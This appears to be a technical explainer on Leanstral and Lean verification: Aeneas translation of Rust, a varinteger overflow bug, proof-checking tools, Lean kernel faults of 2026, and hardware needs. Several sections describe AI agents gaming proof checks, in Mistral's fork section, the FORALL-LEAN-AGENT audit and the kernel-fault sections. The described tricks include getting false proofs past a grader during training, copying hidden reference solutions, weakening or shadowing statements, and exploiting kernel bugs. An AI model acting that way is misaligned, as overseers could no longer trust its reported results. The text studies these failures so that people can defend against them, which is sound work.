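A Rust function can change a variable in place, and it can panic, which means stopping the program with an error. A Lean function only takes arguments and returns a value, so Aeneas has to express both things in terms of values. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, show how this works with a short function, simplified from a real cryptographic algorithm. It computes the remainder of x after division by 3,329 without using the slow division instruction. In slightly different notation, it looks like this:

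```rust
const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168; // 2^32 / Q, rounded up

// only for x below 2*Q: replaces x by its remainder
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let k = (*x * R) >> 32; // the estimated quotient
    *x -= k * Q;
}
```

Aeneas turns it into this:

```lean
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let y ← x * R
  let k ← y >>> 32#i32
  let z ← k * Q
  x - z
```

The Lean version returns the new value of x instead of overwriting the old one. Aeneas can do this without modelling the computer's memory because Rust's ownership rules prevent any other part of the program from reading or changing x while `reduce` is allowed to change it.

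`U64` is the type of whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and `Result` records whether the computation succeeded. It has three forms, as Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, explain: `ok` with a value, `fail` for a panic, and `div` for a computation that never ends. Like TimeM, `Result` is a monad, but it carries failures along instead of step counts. Each arrow takes the value out of an `ok` and continues, or stops and passes on the failure. The three inputs below show what can happen:

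| x | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | The quotient is 1, and 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671 | `ok 1671` |
| 2,173,836 | The quotient is 653, one too many, and 653 × 3,329 = 2,173,837 is larger than x | `fail` |
| 2⁶³ | `x * R` is too large for 64 bits | `fail` |

The second input is the smallest for which the function goes wrong. It is far above the comment's limit of 2 × 3,329 = 6,658, and Ho and colleagues prove that `reduce` is correct below that limit.

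Aeneas has only limited support for Rust code marked `unsafe`, which can bypass some of the language's protections, and none for raw pointers or concurrency. People have to write models by hand for functions that use unsupported features. Mistral does not say how it chose the 57 repositories or how much of their code Aeneas could translate.

### Why the pipeline also tries the negation

If Leanstral overlooked the comment and wrote the property that `reduce` returns the remainder for every x, all four attempts to prove it would fail because the property is false. But attempts to prove true properties also fail. When Amazon's EasyProver, a much stronger prover than Leanstral, worked on 1,997 statements about translated Rust programs for up to 30 minutes each, it left 943 unresolved. The researchers had already removed the statements they had refuted or intended to be false. A pipeline that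 reported every failed proof as a bug would therefore produce many false alarms.

A proof of the negation settles the matter. The property has the form "for all x, P(x)", so its negation is that P fails for at least one x:

$$\neg\,\forall x,\,P(x) \iff \exists x,\,\neg P(x)$$

The natural way to prove this is to name such an x. For `reduce`, Leanstral could offer 2,173,836 and have Lean do the calculation. The programmer then gets an input to run, which is much more useful than a report that a proof attempt failed.

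If all eight attempts fail, the property remains undecided. Mistral does not report how many properties Leanstral wrote, proved or left undecided, so the 47 violations could be a large or a tiny share of the total.

### The overflow in varinteger

Mistral describes one of the bugs, which is in datrs' *varinteger*, a Rust library that stores whole numbers in a variable number of bytes so that small numbers take up less space. The library's entry in a package index, *varinteger* (2018), lists 94 lines of code and a last release in July 2018.

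Negative numbers are a problem for such a format. Computers normally store −1 as 64 ones, which looks like an enormous number and would take ten bytes. Zigzag encoding avoids this by alternating between positive and negative numbers: 0, −1, 1, −2 and 2 become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. dominictarr, in *signed-varint*, the documentation of a JavaScript package that does the same job, gives the rule for encoding. A number n becomes 2n if it is positive, and −2n − 1 if it is negative. Decoding reverses this:

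$$\text{decode}(v) = \begin{cases} v/2 & \text{if } v \text{ is even} \\ -(v+1)/2 & \text{if } v \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

Mistral locates the bug in a function called `sign`, in the expression `value + 1`, which matches the rule for odd numbers. Written directly from the formula, the function would be:

```rust
fn sign(value: u64) -> i64 {
    if value % 2 == 0 {
        (value / 2) as i64
    } else {
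        -(((value + 1) / 2) as i64)
    }
}
```

The largest 64-bit value, 2⁶⁴ − 1, is odd, and adding 1 to it gives a number that doesn't fit in 64 bits. By default, Rust checks for this in debug builds, which programmers use during development, but not in the faster release builds that users get. For this reconstruction, the outcomes are:

| Setting | `value + 1` | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|
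| Exact arithmetic | 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 | −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 |
| Debug build | Overflow | None, because the program crashes |
| Release build | 0 | 0 |
| Lean translation | `fail` | None, because the result is `fail` |

The bug is most dangerous in a release build, where the smallest number the format can store comes back as 0 without warning. The library's documentation, *Crate varinteger*, lists `signed_decode` as a public function, so programs that use the library to read signed numbers could hit the bug.

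This property exposes the bug:

```lean
theorem sign_odd (v : U64) (h : v.val % 2 = 1) :
    ∃ r, sign v = .ok r ∧ 2 * r.val + v.val + 1 = 0
```

Here `.val` turns a machine number into an ordinary whole number. The theorem is that for every odd v, the function succeeds with a result r that satisfies 2r + v + 1 = 0. For v = 7 the result is −4, which satisfies the equation because −8 + 7 + 1 = 0. For v = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the function returns `fail`, so no r exists and the theorem is false.

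A small change in the wording would hide the bug:

```lean
theorem sign_odd_weak (v : U64) (r : I64) (h : v.val % 2 = 1)
    (hr : sign v = .ok r) : 2 * r.val + v.val + 1 = 0
```

This version covers only the inputs on which `sign` succeeds. It is true of the faulty function, for the same reason that `plus2_spec` is true of an infinite loop, so a pipeline that wrote it would prove it and miss the fault. Klaus and colleagues used this form for two theorems about a function in Plonky3, a cryptographic toolkit. Aleph Prover proved both and found that one of them didn't need the hypothesis that keeps a subtraction from going below zero. If the subtraction fails, there is no result, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

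In the reconstruction, `sign` works for every odd value if it uses the expression `-((value / 2) as i64) - 1`. Doing the original addition with more than 64 bits would not be enough, because half of 2⁶⁴ is 2⁶³, which is one too large for a signed 64-bit number. The conversion turns it into −2⁶³, and negating that causes another overflow. After switching to the new expression, a programmer could have Leanstral prove `sign_odd`, which would cover all of the roughly nine billion billion odd inputs.

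### Would ordinary testing have found it?

Mistral says that "testing and fuzzing would typically miss" this case. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Mistral would be right if the inputs were completely random, because only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible values triggers the overflow, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years.

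Fuzzers and property-based testing tools, which check a stated property on generated inputs, deliberately try extreme values such as 0 and the maximum. One programmer who read the announcement wrote a simple test that encodes numbers with varinteger and decodes them again. It produced dozens of failures in under a second, including a different overflow, in a multiplication for the input 2⁶². This test might not have reached the bug in `sign`, but the failures suggest that nobody had tested the library seriously and that the `sign` bug is a poor example of one that only a prover can find.

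Klaus and colleagues make a better case for formal methods. A fuzzer detects only visible failures, such as crashes and endless runs, so it can miss a wrong but plausible answer. In a release build, for example, `sign` returns 0 with no visible failure. A property-based test can catch that, but only if its author thought of the right property and the tool generates the right input. A proof covers every input, though someone still has to choose the right property.

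Mistral did not report running a fuzzer or another model on the same 57 repositories, so readers can't tell how many of the 11 bugs a cheaper method would have found, or how many it would have found that Leanstral missed. The announcement also doesn't give the number of tokens used, so the cost per bug is unknown.

### Eleven genuine bugs from 47 flags

Of the 47 flags, 11 (about 23%) pointed to a genuine bug. Someone looking for new bugs would have had to check more than nine flags, on average, to find each one.

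When Leanstral searches for bugs, its mistakes waste people's time as well as tokens, unlike in tasks with a fixed theorem. If Leanstral has proved the negation of a property, Lean has confirmed that the translated code violates that property. Someone who knows the code still has to judge whether the property was reasonable to expect.

Mistral does not explain what went wrong with the 36. There are at least five possibilities:

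| Possible reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Leanstral inferred the wrong intention | It expects `reduce` to work for every x, not only below 6,658 |
| The intention is right but the Lean statement isn't | The statement has "and" where it needs "if … then" |
| The programmer wanted the crash | Rust's `assert!`, which stops the program on bad input, becomes a `fail` in Lean |
| The bad input never occurs | Every function that calls this one checks the number first |
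| The translation differs from the Rust program | A hand-written model of a library function is wrong |

Wrong intentions and impossible inputs are probably the most common. A function's limits are often written outside it, in a comment or in the code that calls it, or not written down at all, so a model that reads only the function has to guess them. Even the CLEVER specifications, which people wrote from English descriptions, were often wrong.

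Translation errors are hard to rule out. *Corten* (2026), which presents another Rust verification tool, notes that an argument connecting Aeneas's translation to Rust's actual behaviour is still future work. But a translation error should show up quickly, because the programmer can run the Rust program on the counterexample's input and see whether it misbehaves.

Inferring the intention from the code can also make Leanstral miss bugs. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list but returns the second-largest, and its name and comments are vague. Leanstral may infer that the programmer wanted the second-largest. It would then write a property that the faulty code satisfies, and prove it. Overflows are easier to catch because they are almost never intended, whatever the function is for. Mistral describes only the varinteger bug, so it is unclear whether the other ten were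 as simple.

The closest comparison is an agent for Python code, described in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz and DeVoe, 2025). It also infers properties from code and documentation, but it tests them on generated inputs instead of proving them. Across 100 popular packages, 56% of its bug reports were valid, compared with 23% for Leanstral. The 56% is somewhat inflated because, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), it represents 28 of 50 reports drawn from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest. Maaz and DeVoe would have passed on only 32% to the packages' maintainers, so the count depends heavily on what one calls a genuine bug. Mistral does not say who judged its 47 flags, or by what standard.

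The two results don't show that testing is more accurate than proving, because they come from different programming languages and very different models (the Python agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1). Part of the gap may come from how each agent handles failed properties. The Python agent reconsiders each failure and tries to confirm that it is a real bug before reporting it. Maaz and DeVoe also ranked the valuable reports with a scoring guide, and 86% of the 21 highest-scoring reports were valid. Mistral describes no such step. Adding one would take little work, because only 47 properties would need to be judged, each with a proof that the code violates it.

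### AEGIS: fixing the statement before the proof

Amazon's researchers used Aeneas for a different purpose, to produce test problems for provers. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* introduced their pipeline, AEGIS. EasyProver had solved nearly all of PutnamBench but did much worse on the AEGIS problems.

AEGIS starts from programming puzzles on the website LeetCode. One agent writes a solution in Rust, and Aeneas translates it. The pipeline then runs both versions on the same inputs and keeps the program only if it passes the puzzle's tests and the outputs match. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 passed every stage. Comparing the outputs would also help a bug-finding pipeline, since it catches many translation errors before the pipeline uses tokens on a proof.

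Next, a specification agent reads the puzzle's description, the Lean program and some examples, and writes statements about the program. Some are meant to be true and others false, for instance because they leave out a necessary condition. The pipeline then locks the wording of each statement, and a separate agent, EasyProver, tries to prove or refute it.

Freezing a property prevents a prover from weakening it to make the proof easier. An agent that can revise a property after failing to prove it may well end up with something like `sign_odd_weak`. In Mistral's pipeline, Leanstral writes both the properties and the proofs, and the company does not say whether Leanstral can change a property between attempts.

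A frozen statement can still be wrong. AEGIS is less exposed to this than Mistral's pipeline, mainly because its specification agent can read what the program is for in the puzzle description. Before the proof search, AEGIS can also use Plausible, a testing tool for Lean, to try supposedly true statements on sample inputs. Lean then checks any counterexample that Plausible finds. Mistral could have run a similar test before Leanstral's first attempt at each property. A few calculations would then often have exposed a false property, without four failed proofs.

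The researchers drew 2,000 statements from the 11,533 that AEGIS had produced, leaving out those that were supposed to be false. EasyProver proved 1,054, or 52.7%. Its success rate was highest for statements about edge cases, such as an empty list (84.1%), and lowest for explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and guarantees (31.0%).

One of the proofs is about a program that sorts the numbers in even and odd positions of a list separately. The theorem is only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the same length, so a program that replaced every number with 0 would also satisfy it. The finished Lean file still has 336 lines, compared with 67 in the Rust program. The proof has to cover six loops and show that no step reads past the end of a list. EasyProver failed to prove that a merge sort of about the same length, with eight loops, always finishes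 without an error.

Mistral's 11 out of 47 is the share of alarms that were real, while Amazon's 1,054 out of 2,000 is the share of presumably true statements that a prover could prove. Amazon's result still suggests where Leanstral's pipeline is likely to work. `sign` has no loops, and one calculation refutes the property. Klaus and colleagues found in May that people still had to work out loop invariants, the facts that stay true from one round of a loop to the next, because the AI provers they used couldn't. If Leanstral has the same weakness, many properties of longer functions will have ended up undecided, and Mistral's figures don't include those.

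Ho and colleagues rely on published standards for what the code should do, rather than guessing the intention. They work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, whose algorithms are defined by such standards. People and agents translate each standard into Lean, and experts compare the translation with the original, line by line where possible. Agents then write the proofs, but they need a person's approval to edit the specification. The specifications of the standards and processor instructions take up 2,827 lines, compared with 16,680 lines of Rust, so people have much less to review. The project has found minor flaws in SymCrypt's Rust code. Specifying and verifying another algorithm now takes an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review.

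## What a passed check guarantees

In its March announcement, Mistral described Lean as a "perfect verifier" for picking out the valid proofs among several attempts by Leanstral. How well the description fits depends on which of four questions the user wants answered:

1. Did the file compile?
2. Is the theorem the one the user asked for?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Is the kernel sound, so that it never accepts a proof of a false statement?

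A successful build fully answers only the first question. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), Kevin Buzzard set out four similar tests for AI-written Lean: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, nearly half with Lean code, and Buzzard pointed out that for many of these nobody had yet run all four tests.

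### Compiling the file

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. Running `lake build` without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, this is enough for everyday work by an honest author. The guide recommends stronger checks for possibly malicious proofs, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

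Compiling a Lean file can be dangerous because it may contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can do anything the user's account allows, including deleting files. Buzzard therefore put Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before he tried to compile them, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

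A passed check also depends on the Lean version. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's tests to the 26 Lean files behind a small AI-written website. Two of the files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, and only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified a Lean version. The theorems were still true, but a reader using the current version would have seen errors.

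### Reading the statement

Buzzard gives an example of a statement that compiles. In slightly different notation, it looks like this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it, so someone would notice the mistake sooner or later. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous because Lean accepts their proofs, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

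In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, p + q = n. Karazoupis replaced the equation with a subtraction, in effect p + q − n = 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even n from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, but trying n = 20 reveals the error, since 3 + 3 is not 20.

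Reading a statement can also be a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups that Axiom Math proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong entry in the list of groups would very likely have made the theorem false. That argument works for a theorem this demanding, but not for `plus2_spec` or the positivity of factorials, which can easily remain true when definitions are wrong.

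Sometimes the Lean theorem is correct but isn't the one in the paper. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

When Leanstral formalises a handwritten proof, Lean checks only the Lean version. The agent may repair a gap in the original or prove the theorem a different way without mentioning it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This matters a great deal to a referee judging the written argument, but not to a user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

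### Listing the axioms

Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in types built to treat them as the same. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or indirectly.

The axiom list reveals faults that the blue check marks miss. If a theorem's own proof is finished but uses a lemma whose proof ends in `sorry`, the check marks still appear beside the theorem, but the list includes `sorryAx`. Leanstral could easily produce such a proof by accident, since it often works in repositories with unfinished lemmas.

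An axiom is also added when a proof uses native evaluation. Lean then compiles a calculation to machine code and trusts the answer, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. A compiler bug can therefore make Lean accept a false theorem. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* disclosed that the compiled form of a low-level string function gave a different answer from its logical definition. The security company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks. The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in 4.34.0-rc1. The fault was outside the kernel, and `#print axioms` revealed a fourth axiom.

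The list of axioms a theorem uses can change between Lean versions. Artificial Wasteland has a one-line theorem that uses two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, because Lean now finds a different proof of a small fact the theorem depends on. Most users can ignore this change because all three axioms are standard, but it matters to people who deliberately avoid `Classical.choice`.

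### SafeVerify on a small example

SafeVerify automates much of this when the user can write down the required statement in advance. It takes two compiled files, a target and a submission. Suppose the target is:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

def half (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry

theorem half_double (n : Nat) : half (double n) = n := by
  sorry
```

An agent submits:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

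def half (n : Nat) : Nat := n / 2

theorem half_double (n : Nat) : half (double n) = n := by
  unfold half double
  omega
```

The proof replaces both names with their definitions and leaves the arithmetic to the tactic `omega`. According to the documentation of *SafeVerify*, the program carries out these checks:

| Check | This submission | A submission that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every declaration in both files through the kernel | The kernel accepts them all | One whose metaprogram added a theorem without a valid proof |
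| Find each target declaration in the submission, with the same name, kind and type | All three match | One that proves only `half (double 1) = 1` |
| Compare the bodies of completed definitions | `double` is unchanged | One that makes both functions return n, so that the theorem is trivial |
| List the axioms | Only standard ones | One with a leftover `sorry` or a new axiom |
| Look for definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe` | None | One with a function that calls itself forever |

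As with `evens`, the `sorry` in the target's definition of `half` leaves room for a bad answer:

```lean
def half (n : Nat) : Nat := if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 7
```

The theorem concerns only numbers of the form n + n, which are even, so a submission with this definition and a slightly longer proof would pass. For the check to reject this definition, the user would have to add a theorem about odd numbers to the target.

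Less obviously, SafeVerify lets a submission change a definition that looks finished if that definition depends on a `sorry`. If the target also defined `quarter n` as `half (half n)`, the `sorry` in `half` would let the submission change `quarter` too, even to a function that always returns 0. One remedy in the documentation is to have `quarter` take the halving function as an argument, so that it no longer depends on a `sorry`.

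SafeVerify replays only the submitted file, not the files it imports. It also doesn't check for the attributes `implemented_by` and `extern`, which make a compiled program run other code in place of a definition. With one of these, the theorem about `half` could be valid while the program that users run does something else. SafeVerify starts from already compiled files, so it cannot undo damage that a metaprogram did during compilation. The documentation recommends compiling in a sandbox.

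Lean's developers offer a similar program, comparator, which includes the sandbox. It builds the submission there, exports the proof, and replays it outside the sandbox, where the submitted code cannot interfere. It then compares the theorem with a statement the user wrote in a trusted file.

### Mistral's fork and the problem of a rewarded cheat

Mistral AI graded version 1.5's work in the code agent environment with its own fork of SafeVerify, a separate copy that the company can change. If the model makes eight attempts at a theorem that is too hard for it, and only one succeeds, by getting a false proof past the grader, the CISPO formula gives that attempt an advantage of about 2.65. This is more than it would get if a second attempt had also succeeded. Training would therefore reinforce such a trick most strongly on theorems that the model cannot prove.

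The README for Mistral's fork of *SafeVerify* describes no changes. It lists the same checks as the original README but lacks the newer command-line options and the sandbox advice, so Mistral probably copied an earlier version. Mistral may have changed the input, since the July announcement mentions "a list of target theorems", while the documented program compares every declaration in a target file. Mistral may also have made the fork to keep the grader fixed and matched to its version of Lean. The original has separate branches for Lean 4.9.0, 4.14.0, 4.15.0 and 4.20.0, each used to check the published solutions of a particular prover or project.

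Agents that attack the kernel on their own initiative are so far a theoretical worry. Breitner, one of Lean's developers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Agents do, however, find answers they aren't supposed to see. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes submitted proofs that were almost identical to the hidden reference solutions, which the agents had reached through other copies on the disk or through the internet. SafeVerify would accept a copied proof because it is valid. Copying spoils a benchmark or a training run, but it doesn't harm a user who simply needs the theorem.

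### The kernel faults of 2026

For years, people found very few faults in Lean's kernel that affected soundness. In the summer of 2026, AI models found several within weeks.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel had omitted a check on certain definitions of data types, which was a fault in the program rather than in Lean's logic.

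Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. It did so by using an unrelated fault in nanoda that was already fixed in the current version. The table lists the main faults in the order of their fixes, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026):

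| Fixed in | Fault | What would have caught or avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | One that a metaprogram could exploit from inside the kernel's own process | comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The missing check behind the Collatz "disproof" | An up-to-date nanoda, but not comparator with the official kernel alone |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Stored results that made one equality test depend on earlier ones | nanoda |
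| 4.33.1 | A faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, another kernel, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Memory corruption, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Errors in an old version of the library that Lean uses for large numbers | Kernels that don't use the library |

Anyone still on Lean 4.33.0 or earlier should upgrade. SafeVerify alone is not a substitute for upgrading, because it replays proofs through the official kernel and so presumably has the same faults.

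Mistral published version 1.5's results before any of these fixes, but the faults give little reason to doubt those results. According to de Moura, the Collatz fault and the others that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam found with AI by 1 August could be reached only through metaprogramming. Ordinary tactic proofs, like those in the earlier sections, don't hand declarations directly to the kernel. Someone checking an agent's work can treat metaprogramming in the proof of a simple lemma as a warning sign.

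### More than one kernel

The faults led Lean's developers to make it easy to check proofs with several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced the command `lake check`, which comes with Lean 4.35.0. It exports a project and re-checks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels and a hardened variant of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption.

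One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Checking this proof with the official kernel, as was done, is slightly circular, but the proof is very unlikely to contain an accidental exploit.

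A compiler bug can make even a proven algorithm give wrong results. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved with Aeneas, the program from Mistral's bug search, that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug would now have to affect both compilers in the same way to go unnoticed. The added safety takes little time, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

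Checking a proof with other kernels doesn't reveal whether it proves the wrong theorem. Artificial Wasteland's 26 files passed all six kernel checks, but thirteen sentences on the site had claimed more than the files proved.

### The audit in FORALL-LEAN-AGENT

Lwin's FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, from October, combines mechanical checks with a reviewer. One agent writes the proof in an isolated workspace. A program then confirms that the statement is unchanged, lists the axioms, and rejects native evaluation and attributes such as `implemented_by`. It also looks for shadowing, or giving an existing name a new meaning. For example, Mathlib's `IsGreatest` requires a number to be in a set and at least as large as every other member. An agent that redefined the name to require only membership could leave the theorem's text untouched and prove something much easier.

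If the proof passes, a second agent recompiles it without seeing the first agent's history. It looks for weakened statements, unsupported assumptions and circular arguments. The system accepts the proof only if both checks refer to the same digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. This addresses mismatches between the stored and submitted proofs, which had occurred in 5 of 97 cases.

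On PutnamBench, the second agent sent back 10 of the 672 solutions, then accepted revised versions. But the two agents use models from the same family, so they may miss the same errors.

The axiom check made a larger difference on 100 software-verification tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but 88 using only the three standard axioms. The other 12 proofs depended on repository lemmas that contained `sorry` or used native evaluation. The agent added no forbidden axioms of its own.

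Lwin has not released the system and did not test Leanstral with it. A Leanstral user can still copy most of the procedure with ordinary tools.

### What to run on a Leanstral proof

For a routine lemma in the user's own project, with a statement that Leanstral did not write, two checks are enough: `lake build`, and `#print axioms` for the theorem. The user should run both after the session, even if Leanstral has already done so. More should follow if other people will rely on the result, or if the agent ran for hours without supervision:

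1. Before the session, save the statement and its definitions in a file outside the folder where Leanstral works. Try the definitions on a few small cases, including 0 and the empty list.
2. Afterwards, copy the project into a sandbox without network access once its dependencies are in place. Build it with the Lean version named in `lean-toolchain`.
3. Compare the result with the saved file, using comparator or a copy of SafeVerify that matches the Lean version. Read any definition that Leanstral was free to write.
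4. Run `#print axioms` on each theorem that matters.
5. On Lean 4.35.0 or later, run `lake check --paranoid`. For an older project, use comparator with a current copy of nanoda.

The last command also prints a list of axioms, but the list covers everything in the export, including Lean's own basic library. When Artificial Wasteland ran the command on a project whose only theorem used no axioms, it still listed all three, so this list cannot replace the fourth step.

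If the result is a program, the user should also search the source for `implemented_by` and `extern`, and test the compiled version on ordinary inputs.

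## Running Leanstral on one's own hardware

Mistral AI no longer hosts either version of Leanstral. Both are still free to download, but their weights don't fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

### Why every expert has to be in memory

Although only 6.5 billion parameters are active for any one token, the router picks four of the 128 experts afresh for each token in each layer. If it picked at random, the chance that a particular expert was still unused after n tokens would be

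$$\left(1-\frac{4}{128}\right)^n$$

If routing were even, about 4% of the experts would still be unused after 100 tokens and 0.2% after 200, so even a short proof would use nearly every expert. Real routing is less even, but nobody knows in advance which experts a proof will need. A program could leave unused experts on disk and load them on demand, but it might then have to read up to 3.6 GB for a single token, which would take a large part of a second even on a fast disk.

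The weights need 119 billion times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight to give bytes:

| Bits per weight | Weights | Weights and a 200,000-token cache |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 238 GB | 243 GB |
| 8 | 119 GB | 124 GB |
| 5 | 74 GB | 79 GB |
| 4 | 60 GB | 64 GB |
| 3 | 45 GB | 49 GB |

Mistral released version 1.5 with 8-bit weights, so 119 GB is the size of the uncompressed model. sahilchachra (2026) converted the weights to 16 bits for programs that need that format. The conversion loses no information and adds no precision, but it doubles the memory required.

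### The cache for a long context

The last column of the table includes the attention cache. For every token in its context, the model keeps some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it writes a new token. Leanstral uses a compressed form called multi-head latent attention. It stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, which all 32 of the layer's attention heads share. The size of the cache in bytes is

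$$\text{cache} = n \cdot L \cdot (r + d) \cdot b$$

where n is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, r the length of the compressed list, d the extra numbers that record the token's position, and b the bytes per number. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration* lists the default dimensions of the Mistral 4 family: 36 layers, with r = 256 and d = 64. These defaults also give 116 billion parameters for the experts, which matches the published totals for Leanstral. At two bytes per number, each token takes 23,040 bytes, and 200,000 tokens take 4.6 GB.

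A user called William published a log that confirms the formula. In *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, his server reserved 19.55 GB for 910,897 tokens of the parent model's cache. The formula gives 20.99 billion bytes, which is exactly 19.55 in the binary gigabytes that such programs often use. (A binary gigabyte is about 7% larger than a billion bytes.)

Without the compression, each attention head would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value. The cache would be almost 26 times as large, or 118 GB for 200,000 tokens. Some programs that run the model expand the cache this way, so the choice of program can matter as much as the choice of compressed weights.

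### Servers for the uncompressed version 1.5

Mistral AI recommends running version 1.5 with vLLM 0.24.0 or later, splitting the model over four GPUs and limiting the context to 200,000 tokens. It doesn't name a GPU model. The following table is a calculation, not a list of tested set-ups:

| GPUs | Weights on each | Left on each | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 80 GB | 30 GB | 50 GB | Fits, with room for several long sessions |
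| Two with 141 GB | 60 GB | 81 GB | Fits, with room for several long sessions |
| Two with 80 GB | 60 GB | 20 GB | Fits, but probably needs a shorter context |
| One with 183 GB | 119 GB | 64 GB | Fits on paper |

The free space has to hold the cache and the server's working memory. It is safest to assume that each GPU needs a full copy of the cache, in which case one session at the 200,000-token limit takes 4.6 GB on every GPU.

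Advice for the parent model supports most of the table. The launch command in Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* uses two GPUs and lets vLLM take 80% of their memory. On 80 GB cards, that would leave about 4 GB each after the weights, less than the 6 GB that the parent's full 262,144-token window needs. Two 141 GB cards would have ample room by this arithmetic, but vLLM's *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* suggests halving the context limit, halving it again, or switching to 4-bit weights if they run out of memory at full context, so working memory evidently takes a lot of space. The same guide recommends two 183 GB cards for the 8-bit weights, although one card should hold them.

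### Compressed versions

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. In the method that mvid, in *Leanstral-1.5-119B-A6B-MLX-4bit*, used for Macs, every 64 weights form a group with its own scale s and offset c. The file stores a small whole number q for each weight, and the program computes the weight as

$$w \approx s \cdot q + c$$

With 4 bits, q can be any whole number from 0 to 15. Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.030 and 0.045. The 16 available values are then 0.005 apart, and a weight of 0.0123 is rounded to 0.010. With 3 bits there are only eight values, and the largest possible error roughly doubles.

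Storing the scale and offset at 16 bits each adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses about 4.5 bits per weight. Version 1.5 in mvid's format averages 4.59 because some parts stay at higher precision. These include the routers, which mvid keeps at 8 bits because a small error there can send a token to the wrong expert.

| Version | Made by | Average bits per weight | Weights | Intended machine |
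|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | mvid | 5.6 | 83 GB | Mac with at least 96 GB |
| March | mvid | 3.6 | 54 GB | Mac with at least 64 GB |
| 1.5 | mvid | 4.6 | 68 GB | Mac |
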